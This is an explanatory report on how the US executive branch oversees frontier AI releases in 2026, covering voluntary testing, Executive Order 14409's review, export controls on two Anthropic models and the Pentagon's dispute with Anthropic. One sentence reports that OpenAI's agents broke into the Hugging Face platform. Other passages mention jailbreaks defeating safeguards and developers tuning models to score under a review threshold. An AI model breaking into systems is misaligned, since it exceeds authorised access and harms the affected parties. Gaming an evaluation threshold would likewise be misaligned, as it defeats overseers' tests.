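# Government oversight of frontier AI releases: how executive bodies negotiate with developers before restricting a model

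## What does a government oversee when a frontier model is released?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available. Few companies can afford to build one. The main American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and most people use their models through chat applications or other companies' software built on them. Governments take an interest in these releases mostly because a few of the models' skills can be used for good or harm. A model that is good at repairing software is also good at finding the flaws that attackers exploit, and officials have similar worries about biology and chemistry.

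No American public body has to approve a frontier model before the public can use it. Officials may instead examine a model, comment on it or make requests of its developer at several points, and they have a few legal powers that Congress wrote with other products in mind.

### A release, step by step

First, the developer's own staff measure what the new model can do and attack it as a hostile user would, which is called red-teaming. They also add safeguards, which stop the model from giving certain kinds of help once people are using it. One common safeguard is a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks those that look harmful. Users who want the blocked help look for a jailbreak, a way to make the model give it anyway. Officials have little control over this stage. They can ask what the staff found, but the company can decline to answer.

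Some developers then let outsiders test the model. The American government's tester is a small centre within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It works under voluntary agreements with developers. By 5 May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often hand over a copy with its safeguards reduced or removed, because a test of the guarded model mostly measures the safeguards, which a jailbreak can defeat soon after launch. The centre's role is advisory. Its tasks, as listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards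 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, cover evaluations, guidelines and voluntary agreements, but the list gives it no power to stop a launch.

A government can also oversee early access. In a staged release, the developer opens the model first to a small group of organisations, its trusted partners, and later to wider groups. Partners can use the model without installing it. For example, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced that the model was available through Amazon's cloud, but only to approved customers. Officials can ask who is on the list, suggest names, or request access for their own agencies.

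Under a licensing regime, a regulator could refuse to allow a public launch. The United States has no such regime for AI models. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 to set up a voluntary review, and the order includes a clause against reading it as a licensing regime (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). An official who wants to delay a launch therefore has to persuade the developer. Lawyers writing on Mondaq, a legal analysis site, cite press reports that the administration did this in mid-2026, when it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a smaller group of approved organisations.

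After launch, the developer watches for misuse and adjusts the safeguards, and the government centre may keep testing the model. If a problem appears, the developer can tighten a classifier, cut off some users or withdraw the model. Officials can ask for any of these steps and can sometimes order one. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Export controls are legal requirements to hold a licence before sending a listed item or technology abroad or to certain users. Lawyers writing on Mondaq describe the order as the first use of these controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

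### Hosted models and published weights

That order gave Anthropic 90 minutes. Such a deadline is conceivable only because most frontier models are hosted on servers run by the developer or a cloud partner. A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets during training. Users of a hosted model send requests and receive answers, but never hold the file. Because every request passes through those servers, the developer can change a classifier between one request and the next, close an account, or switch the model off everywhere.

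Other developers publish the weights. Anybody can then download the file, run it on their own hardware, share copies, and alter it until the safeguards no longer work. The developer cannot change or withdraw those copies, so a government that wants to influence an open-weight model has to do so before publication. Afterwards it can still study the model and warn people about it. The American centre did such a study of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai published on 16 June 2026.

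Restricting a hosted model therefore delays access to its capabilities, and the length of the delay depends on how far behind the open models are. In April 2026, Anthropic's co-founder and policy chief, Jack Clark, guessed that other companies would match his firm's newest model within a few months, and that Chinese open-weight models would do so a year to a year and a half after that (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, Associated Press). Clark had an interest in making preparation sound urgent, but if he is roughly right, restricting one American developer delays general access to a capability by a year or two at most.

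### The American bodies involved

Several offices have a part in a release, and their jobs overlap. Many of the tasks in this table come from Executive Order 14409.

| Body | Where it sits | Its part in a release |
|---|---|---|
| White House staff | Under the president | The chief of staff and the science adviser deal with developers' executives; the budget office sets conditions for agencies' own use of models |
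| National Cyber Director | In the White House | Coordinates cyber policy and advises on which models need special review |
| Treasury | Cabinet department | Looks after the financial system's exposure to cyberattack; shares the lead on the voluntary review; forms a clearinghouse for software flaws |
| Commerce | Cabinet department | Houses the next two bodies |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | In Commerce | Administers export controls and can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter |
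| CAISI, later CAISSI | In NIST, in Commerce | Signs voluntary testing agreements and leads unclassified evaluations |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | In the Defense Department | Its director decides, by a classified threshold, which models count as "covered frontier models" |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | In Homeland Security | Directs the defence of civilian federal networks and helps hospitals, banks and utilities obtain defensive tools |

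Export licensing is the coercive power in the table. The rest is mostly testing, coordination and persuasion, and during 2026 that work shifted towards the White House. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had, around April, invited the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to co-manage the testing centre. According to the same report, three of the centre's senior officials were moving to the White House. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics of the move fear that officials could soften the centre's findings to suit the industry,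 while its defenders expect it to give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

### History: 2023 to 2025

The federal government began with voluntary commitments that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) gave the Biden administration in July 2023. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the commitments. The first was to have both their own staff and outsiders test the security of AI systems before release.

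On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of certain powerful models to test them by red-teaming and report to the federal government. He relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) suggested that most AI systems might fall outside the requirement, because it applied only to models that posed a serious risk to security and met certain technical criteria. Even for those models, the order required developers to provide information but not to get approval before release.

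The government continued to sign voluntary agreements alongside the duty. On 29 August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum with the testing centre, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was to receive their major new models before and after public release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* adds that the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

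Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting duty. In June 2025 Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and shifted its focus towards AI's commercial potential, though it kept its evaluation work, as Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported. The voluntary agreements continued. CAISI renegotiated the earlier ones to fit the new administration's priorities, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. So by early 2026 the government had a way to test models before release, but developers were under no general requirement to take part.

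### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for being hard to attack. Another, 16 years old, was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic wrote that the model found nearly all of the flaws without human steering.

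Anthropic responded to its discovery with Project Glasswing. It gave the model to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was for them to find and repair flaws before attackers obtained a comparable model. Anthropic would not release models this capable more widely until it had better safeguards, which it planned to test first on a less dangerous model.

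These were Anthropic's claims about its own product, and some industry experts suspected they were marketing. Outside evidence partly supported the company. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and found it a "step up" over earlier models, though it claimed less than Anthropic had, saying that the model could exploit systems with weak security. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI and one of Anthropic's sharpest critics, said he would give the company credit on cyber.

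*Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) described the launch as a departure from how companies had released proprietary frontier models. It was also new for Washington, because Anthropic decided who could use the model and federal agencies wanted access. The Treasury sought the model to find flaws in its own systems, while CISA and parts of the intelligence community were already testing it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House*.

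An earlier dispute complicated federal agencies' requests for Anthropic's model. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans. In February, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk. A federal judge blocked enforcement of Trump's directive in March, but the litigation continued. Because the president had publicly banned the company, the agencies' requests went up to the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. A Trump adviser described the escalation in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

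Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April. Both sides called the meeting productive. The White House said the meeting had covered "shared approaches and protocols" for the spread of the technology, and it planned to continue the conversation with other AI companies, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported. Most other details come from unnamed officials, who disagreed with one another. One complained that Anthropic was using a "Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government"; another said that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use the company's products.

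The administration had entered the talks with two roles. As a potential customer, it had reason to want quick access, but as the protector of networks that the model could help someone attack, it had reason to be cautious. A White House official told the Associated Press that any new technology the government might use would need a technical period for evaluation. Strictly speaking, the remark was about procurement, but less than seven weeks later Executive Order 14409 invited developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before other trusted partners received them.

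### Negotiation and rule, targeted measure and broad halt

The April meeting was an informal negotiation, in which officials and a developer use meetings, calls or letters to agree on what the developer will do. The terms may never become public, they bind nobody else, and the developer is free to refuse if it can bear the consequences. A formal rule, by contrast, is published and applies to everyone within its scope. It sets the conditions in advance, and a court can check whether officials followed them.

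Some instruments lie in between. BIS can send an "is informed" letter, which tells one exporter that it needs a licence for one product. The letter binds that exporter, and BIS does not have to issue a general rule first. The lawyers on Mondaq warn that requirements made this way can change or disappear at short notice. They also ask how voluntary a government review can be when the government has just applied export controls to a developer that gave officials an early look at its model.

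Restrictions differ in breadth. A targeted measure restricts only the capability, user or use that causes the concern. For example, under the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic expanded on 6 October 2026, vetted security professionals apply for one of three tiers of access to the company's strongest models, with fewer classifiers blocking their requests. A broad halt removes a whole model from all or most users. A targeted measure can become a broad halt, as happened with the June order. It applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not separate them from its other users, so it switched off both models worldwide.

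## How does the United States review models before release?

An American developer can voluntarily show the government a new model before launch by signing a testing agreement with CAISI (now CAISSI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, or by using the review that President Trump ordered in June. The two processes overlap. The framework for carrying out Executive Order 14409, which set up the review, is secret, so outsiders have to rely on the public order, a few official remarks and the accounts of people who attended or heard about a White House briefing.

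### Section 3 of the order

Section 3 gave officials 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to design the review. The departments of the Treasury, Defense (through the director of the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) took charge. They had to consult the White House chief of staff, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department (through the director of NIST). CAISI does not appear in the text printed in the Federal Register.

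Clause (a) requires officials to build a classified benchmark to test models' advanced cyber capabilities, and to choose the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and the director of CISA. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see how its own model scored. Under Section 5, the order creates no rights that a court could enforce.

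Under the order's wording, only cyber skill counts, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order itself does not define a covered frontier model.

Under clause (b), the voluntary framework would let a developer ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer could give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", under rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The developer could also work with officials to choose those partners, with the aim of strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

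The 30-day period ends when the partners get the model, so the public may wait much longer. If officials receive a model on 1 September, partners receive it on 1 October, and the developer keeps it with partners for six weeks, the public gets it in mid-November, about ten weeks after the government did. The order sets no maximum length for the partner stage and no minimum for the government stage, so a developer could give officials a model two days before its partners get it. The order also does not provide for officials to approve or reject anything when the period ends.

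Clause (c) prohibits reading section 3 as authority for a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. But section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have by law, so Commerce could use export controls against two Anthropic models ten days after the signing without breaching the order.

According to the Congressional Research Service, a voluntary review could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, officials draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the problem. Companies that take part may get closer cooperation with the security agencies, but may also face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-teaming results. The government would then hold sensitive details that hackers would like to steal.

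### Ninety days, fourteen or thirty

In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful models, 15 months after Trump had set out to free the industry from government constraints. The change came after developers built models that could search for security flaws, with Anthropic's Mythos first among them.

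Drafts of an order leaked over the following weeks. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days of early access, but some people involved were pushing for around 14, according to a CNN report relayed by New Kerala (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing the framework with the White House at the time.

Trump was due to sign the executive order on AI on 21 May but called it off. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the full draft and reports of why he cancelled the signing. According to Politico, David Sacks had taken the industry's concerns to Trump the night before. Sacks argued that the companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary framework might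 one day become mandatory. Another explanation in Politico was that leading chief executives could not attend the ceremony and planned to send subordinates. On the other side, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders had urged Trump to sign, and wanted more oversight of "potentially dangerous" models.

The leaked draft already contained the clause against mandatory licensing, in the same words Trump later signed. The Next Web described the original draft as a mandatory 90-day review, which is wrong for at least this version. An earlier draft may have been stricter, since Gizmodo had noticed signs of a reversal in that month's leaks. Sacks's worry that the process could gradually become compulsory makes more sense as a prediction about future officials than as a reading of the text.

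Section 3 changed in two substantive ways between the leaked draft and the signed order. The 90 days were cut to 30, and the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, replaced the director as the person officials had to consult. The second change gave Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs both the testing centre and export licensing, a formal place in designing the review. It is unclear who asked for it.

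The companies got a review period a third as long as the draft's, though still about twice as long as advocates of a short review had wanted. In *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a fact sheet issued with the order, White House officials contrasted the result with Biden's "top-down" approach and wrote that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers".

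### The testing centre's agreements

CAISI's agreements predate the order and do not depend on it. Anthropic and OpenAI have had theirs since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI since May 2026. Meta was not a signatory.

The agreements let the centre test models, and the 2024 pair also provided for joint safety research. As far as their public descriptions show, no developer has promised to wait for the centre's findings, act on them or seek its consent before a launch. The Congressional Research Service noted that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The centre can therefore tell a developer about a serious weakness without disclosing it publicly. The arrangement is voluntary, and no penalty has been announced for a developer that stops sending models, though doing so may annoy officials.

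The order added the classified threshold and gave officials a say in who gets a model early. The second is probably the bigger change for a company that already works with the centre. Shortly before officials briefed the companies in August, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that people expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. If so, the tests would be familiar, but developers would now discuss their choice of early customers with the White House.

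### What is known of the August framework

Official information is limited. On 3 August, a White House official told reporters that the framework had been ready by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which had commented on a draft. When asked about publication, the official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

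On 30 October, the National Cyber Director's office answered a request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law that lets anyone ask for federal records. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from the little-known news site Bot Mutiny, summarises the office's letter and its index. The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The office withheld it in full.

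Everything else comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about a staff-level meeting at the White House on 4 August. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies there included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and that those present agreed to the arrangement.

Axios published the fullest account that day. Its sources described a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, with no clear definition of the last two. Open models are exempt, and the text explicitly rules out any reading that would restrict them after release. The order does not contain this exemption or distinguish between hosted models and published weights. The exemption is also odd because officials can influence an open-weight model only before publication,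 and the framework gives up that chance if the leaks are right.

Officials may not have settled whether to include open models. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials at the same meeting had talked of adding them later. Nolan found that some companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model.

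According to the sources, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment during the 30 days, with detailed logs of who used it, and several officials from different offices would review it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. Employees would have limited access to the model, but Axios did not specify whose employees. Nolan took it to mean the developer's own staff. A limit on government staff alone would be an ordinary security measure, but if Nolan is right, the framework would restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model, which many earlier proposals for AI governance did not.

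By September, several parts of the procedure were still not agreed. Sources told Axios that companies did not know how to approach the government, who would review a model or which models were covered. One source paraphrased the definition as "you know when you're making" a new frontier model. Companies could not easily check the wording. Industry had sent back edits on a draft, but officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the final version when they presented it, so participants were working largely from memory. That restriction may explain why Semafor reported on the day of the meeting that the big developers had yet to see any details, although Axios reported that they had commented on a draft.

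The final version also lacked a process for companies to report incidents publicly, which stood out after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. In October, the testing centre, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation, including notifying the government (ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). Notifying the government covers part of the gap but does not inform the public.

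OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company submitted its GPT-6 Astra model for review, according to CBS News. The government's index lists 28 records, nearly all of them emails to AI developers, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. They run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework. According to the index, the names were derived from confidential customer lists sent to the National Cyber Director's office. The joint choice of partners in clause (b) may therefore consist of the developer sending a list of customers and officials marking the ones they accept.

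Washington seems to want to test new models before foreign governments do. In autumn 2026, the National Cyber Director's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them, according to Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek summary of a Politico report. A senior American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, but Anthropic had not given it Claude Mythos 5.1.

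### The clearinghouse and Gold Eagle

Early access helps defenders only if someone fixes the flaws they find. A model like Mythos Preview can find thousands, and several organisations scanning the same software may all report one flaw while missing another. The software's maintainers then have to work out which reports are real and which are urgent.

Section 2 of the order gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate scanning so that participants do not duplicate or disrupt one another's work, confirm which flaws are genuine, and decide which to fix first and how to distribute the patches.

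The clearinghouse started in July under the name Gold Eagle, according to TecnoAndroid's Italian article *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*. The article also said the government had not disclosed the participants, the contract terms or the legal basis. Funding is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

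The August FOIA request covered the terms that companies accept when they join Gold Eagle. The government's index lists no such record, even though the Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, was one of the bodies that responded. There may be no written terms, or another agency may hold them, since CISA and the NSA were not part of the case. There is no public evidence yet of how many flaws Gold Eagle has helped to fix, so outsiders cannot judge whether the weeks of early access are worthwhile.

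### Should the framework be secret?

According to the Daily Signal, defenders of the secrecy cite national security and the fact that the document is still changing. There are good reasons to keep parts of the review secret. If a developer knew the tests, it could tune a model to score just below the threshold. If the names of trusted partners were public, attackers would know which organisations hold a powerful model, and companies have commercial reasons to keep their customer lists private. Officials can also revise a private document quickly as the technology changes, without defending every draft.

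These arguments are much stronger for keeping the benchmark and the partner lists secret than for keeping the procedure secret. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but told the Daily Signal that there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". How a company enters the review, which offices take part and what happens after 30 days are administrative facts, and it is hard to see how an attacker would use them.

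Officials have withheld more than this distinction allows. In the October letter, the National Cyber Director's office claimed that it could not release even part of any record. It withheld the framework under three FOIA exemptions. The first covers information classified for national security, the second covers information that another law keeps confidential (here the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015), and the third covers internal deliberations, presidential communications and legal advice. The first exemption is hard to reconcile with the 3 August remark, in which a White House official defended keeping something secret while implying that it was unclassified. The order classifies the benchmark but does not mention classifying the framework.

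Critics came from several political camps. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, called the decision disappointing and argued that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, filed his own FOIA request and said that a final agency decision is a "textbook" public record. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market group, told Semafor that the administration was heading for a "de facto licensing regime". The same article, *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, also reported a practical complaint from industry that companies outside the briefing may decline to join because they do not know what they would be joining.

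Critics also argue that secrecy favours large firms. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview. Smaller developers told Nolan they feared that customers would prefer closed models because these look "government-approved". If so, open models could lose sales because they are exempt from review.

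The evidence is mixed on whether review favors large firms. They bear the burden of it, giving up weeks and accepting limits on their own models. Nvidia, a leading American developer of open-weight models, was among the firms present. Some experts expect the exemption to help open developers, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, told Axios that it could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost" (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)). Nobody has yet produced evidence that customers are moving to reviewed models. Large firms clearly do have an information advantage. They commented on the draft, heard the final version and can plan a launch around it, while a developer whose next model may cross the threshold for the first time has to guess. Publishing the procedure would remove most of that advantage with little harm to security.

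Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued the National Cyber Director's office, the Commerce and Treasury departments and the White House science office on 1 September, after asking for the records in August. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) sets out the group's case that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, with no oversight from Congress, and that it has retaliated against an AI company before. The claim about companies overstates the order, which gives officials no power to refuse a release. The claim about customers is more accurate, given the emails that clear trusted partners by name.

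Allen also objects that the government has shown no legal authority for the framework. A voluntary programme needs less authority than a compulsory one, but the official answer was still odd. The only record the government cited on the point was a draft of the executive order dated 24 May, three days after the cancelled signing. It also withheld that draft, which contained discussion between the National Cyber Director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel.

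Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record in mid-September and reached an agreement with the government that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. But in October the government released none of the records it had found. By early December 2026 the administration had apparently not published the framework, no copy seems to have leaked, and there were no reports of a court ruling on whether the exemptions hold.

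## What legal powers can the executive use to halt a model?

A developer can legally decline every step of the voluntary review. Declining is still risky because the Commerce Department can require export licences for a model, and the Pentagon can stop buying from the company and tell its contractors to do the same.

No statute gives the executive the power to halt AI models as such. Officials have used laws that Congress wrote for exports and military purchasing, and have threatened to use one written for wartime production. They could not simply have made the June review compulsory. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) says courts would immediately block a permit scheme without a plausible statutory basis, and the executive order does not name one. The article describes a style of government in which officials control something that others need, such as access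 to foreign markets or federal money, and use that control to reward, punish and set rules.

### Export control

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main statute on exports of civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items and decides which destinations and users need a licence. Wilful violators face up to 20 years in prison, so few companies would defy an order they thought unlawful and contest it later.

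Section 1758 of the Act covers technologies too new to be on the list. It directs several departments to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, and Commerce then sets controls on them. At a minimum, Commerce must require a licence for exports to countries under an American embargo, including an arms embargo such as the one on China.

If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled technology to a colleague who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India, even though nothing has left the country. Lawyers call it a deemed export.

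BIS also requires a licence to export any item, even one not on its control list, if the exporter knows that a military-intelligence body in China, Russia or certain other countries will receive it. Americans need a licence to provide services that support these bodies, so the rule can apply even when no controlled item crosses a border.

Section 1758 also mentions letters from BIS to individual companies as an interim control. BIS sent such letters to Nvidia in 2025 about products bound for China, according to Mondaq.

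In a letter to Anthropic on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on the Act's power over emerging technologies to require a licence for exports of the two models to any country and for transfers to foreign nationals anywhere. He cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Reuters saw a copy of the letter, and its report appears in The Straits Times as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

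The restriction was much broader than the reason for it. The military-intelligence rule would have covered users whom Anthropic knew, or officials had identified, as working for such bodies. Lutnick's letter covered every foreigner, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned other businesses that they might be making deemed exports if a foreign employee could reach the models indirectly, for instance through a sales or coding tool that sends requests to Anthropic.

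Commerce seems to have used its emerging-technology power, section 1758, for the first time in a letter to stop a single company's AI models. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the power before in any form, but that is probably too strong, since Commerce cited it in a 2022 rule on four technologies, including chip-design software.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

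Other experts told Reuters that developers generally do not export AI models, because customers use them remotely and the regulations do not control remote access. For example, when a customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, she sends text to a server and gets text back, but the weights stay on the server. She receives neither the model nor the technology for building one, so it is hard to say what Anthropic exported to Canada.

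The government's record supports the experts. Commerce advised cloud companies in 2009 and 2011 that providing computing power to foreign customers is not in itself an export. The Biden administration's general rule on frontier models, written in January 2025, required licences for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, and the Trump administration dropped that rule in May. In 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under the Act, which would have had little purpose if the Act already covered it.

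Commerce did not answer Reuters' questions about its authority. It could argue that the Act's definition of technology includes information needed to develop, produce or use an item, and that a model's answer may contain such information. That argument would justify controls on certain answers more easily than a ban on a whole model. Commerce would have a better case for restricting foreign employees who handle the weights, since they do receive the technology, but they were a tiny share of the people Lutnick's letter covered.

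A challenger could also object to the procedure. Section 1758 requires public notice and a chance to comment as part of identifying an emerging technology. Commerce asked for comments in November 2018 on a list of broad fields, including artificial intelligence, and could claim that this was enough. A challenger would reply that asking about a whole field did not identify the specific abilities of two models that did not yet exist. This matters because the section allows interim controls, including letters, only on technology identified through that process.

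Companies have difficulty getting a court to hear a challenge to export controls. They usually challenge agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules and how judges review them, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts export controls from that law's provisions on rulemaking and court review. A company can still bring a constitutional claim. It can also argue that the Commerce Department plainly exceeded its powers, but that argument rarely succeeds. The Chinese textile maker Changji Esquel tried it after Commerce put the company on an export blacklist. In 2022, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit found that Esquel was unlikely to win.

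Anthropic chose to negotiate. But according to Mondaq, Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over the June directive, alleging that its Canadian teams' loss of access had significantly hurt its business. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, so the judge may never have to decide whether using a model remotely counts as an export.

### Free speech and major questions

The First Amendment makes courts suspicious of prior restraints, which block publication in advance. The closest precedent for AI models concerns encryption. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government told him he needed a licence. A district court treated his source code as speech, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed. It objected that officials could delay publication with no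 firm deadline or review by a judge. But the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules, so the decision binds no court.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how governments could restrict dangerous models, concludes that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. Engineers share ideas by writing, reading and teaching algorithms. Weights are trillions of numbers that people don't read to discuss ideas, and the study compares them with object code, the form of a program that only a machine reads. On this view, Bernstein's case would help a researcher who publishes a training method more than a company that publishes a model.

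Halting a hosted model raises a different question about speech, because users lose a tool for writing. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat text that a person produces with a model as that person's speech. They also note that the Supreme Court has protected listeners as well as speakers, even when the speech was foreign propaganda. They still think approval rules for model releases could survive, because courts accept some licensing schemes with enough procedural safeguards.

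The June letter gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply and almost no route to a judge, and the Bernstein panel objected to a similar lack of safeguards. The government would answer that it was restricting what the software does, such as finding security flaws, and that courts since Bernstein have considered how functional software is. This is a serious argument when applied to a hacking tool, but a weaker one for a general-purpose model that most customers use for other things.

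Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court expects clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims power over a matter of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that a licensing regime for AI would therefore need a new statute. Commerce could argue that a letter about two models is far short of a licensing regime, but that argument would weaken as the department handled more models this way. Commerce would also invoke national security, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had not applied the doctrine in that area.

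### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government is also a very large customer, and in 2026 the Pentagon tried to use this position against Anthropic. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the most detailed account and relies mostly on undisputed facts.

Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, opened talks about adding Claude to its GenAI.mil platform and insisted on a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law had not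 anticipated how AI could be used for surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

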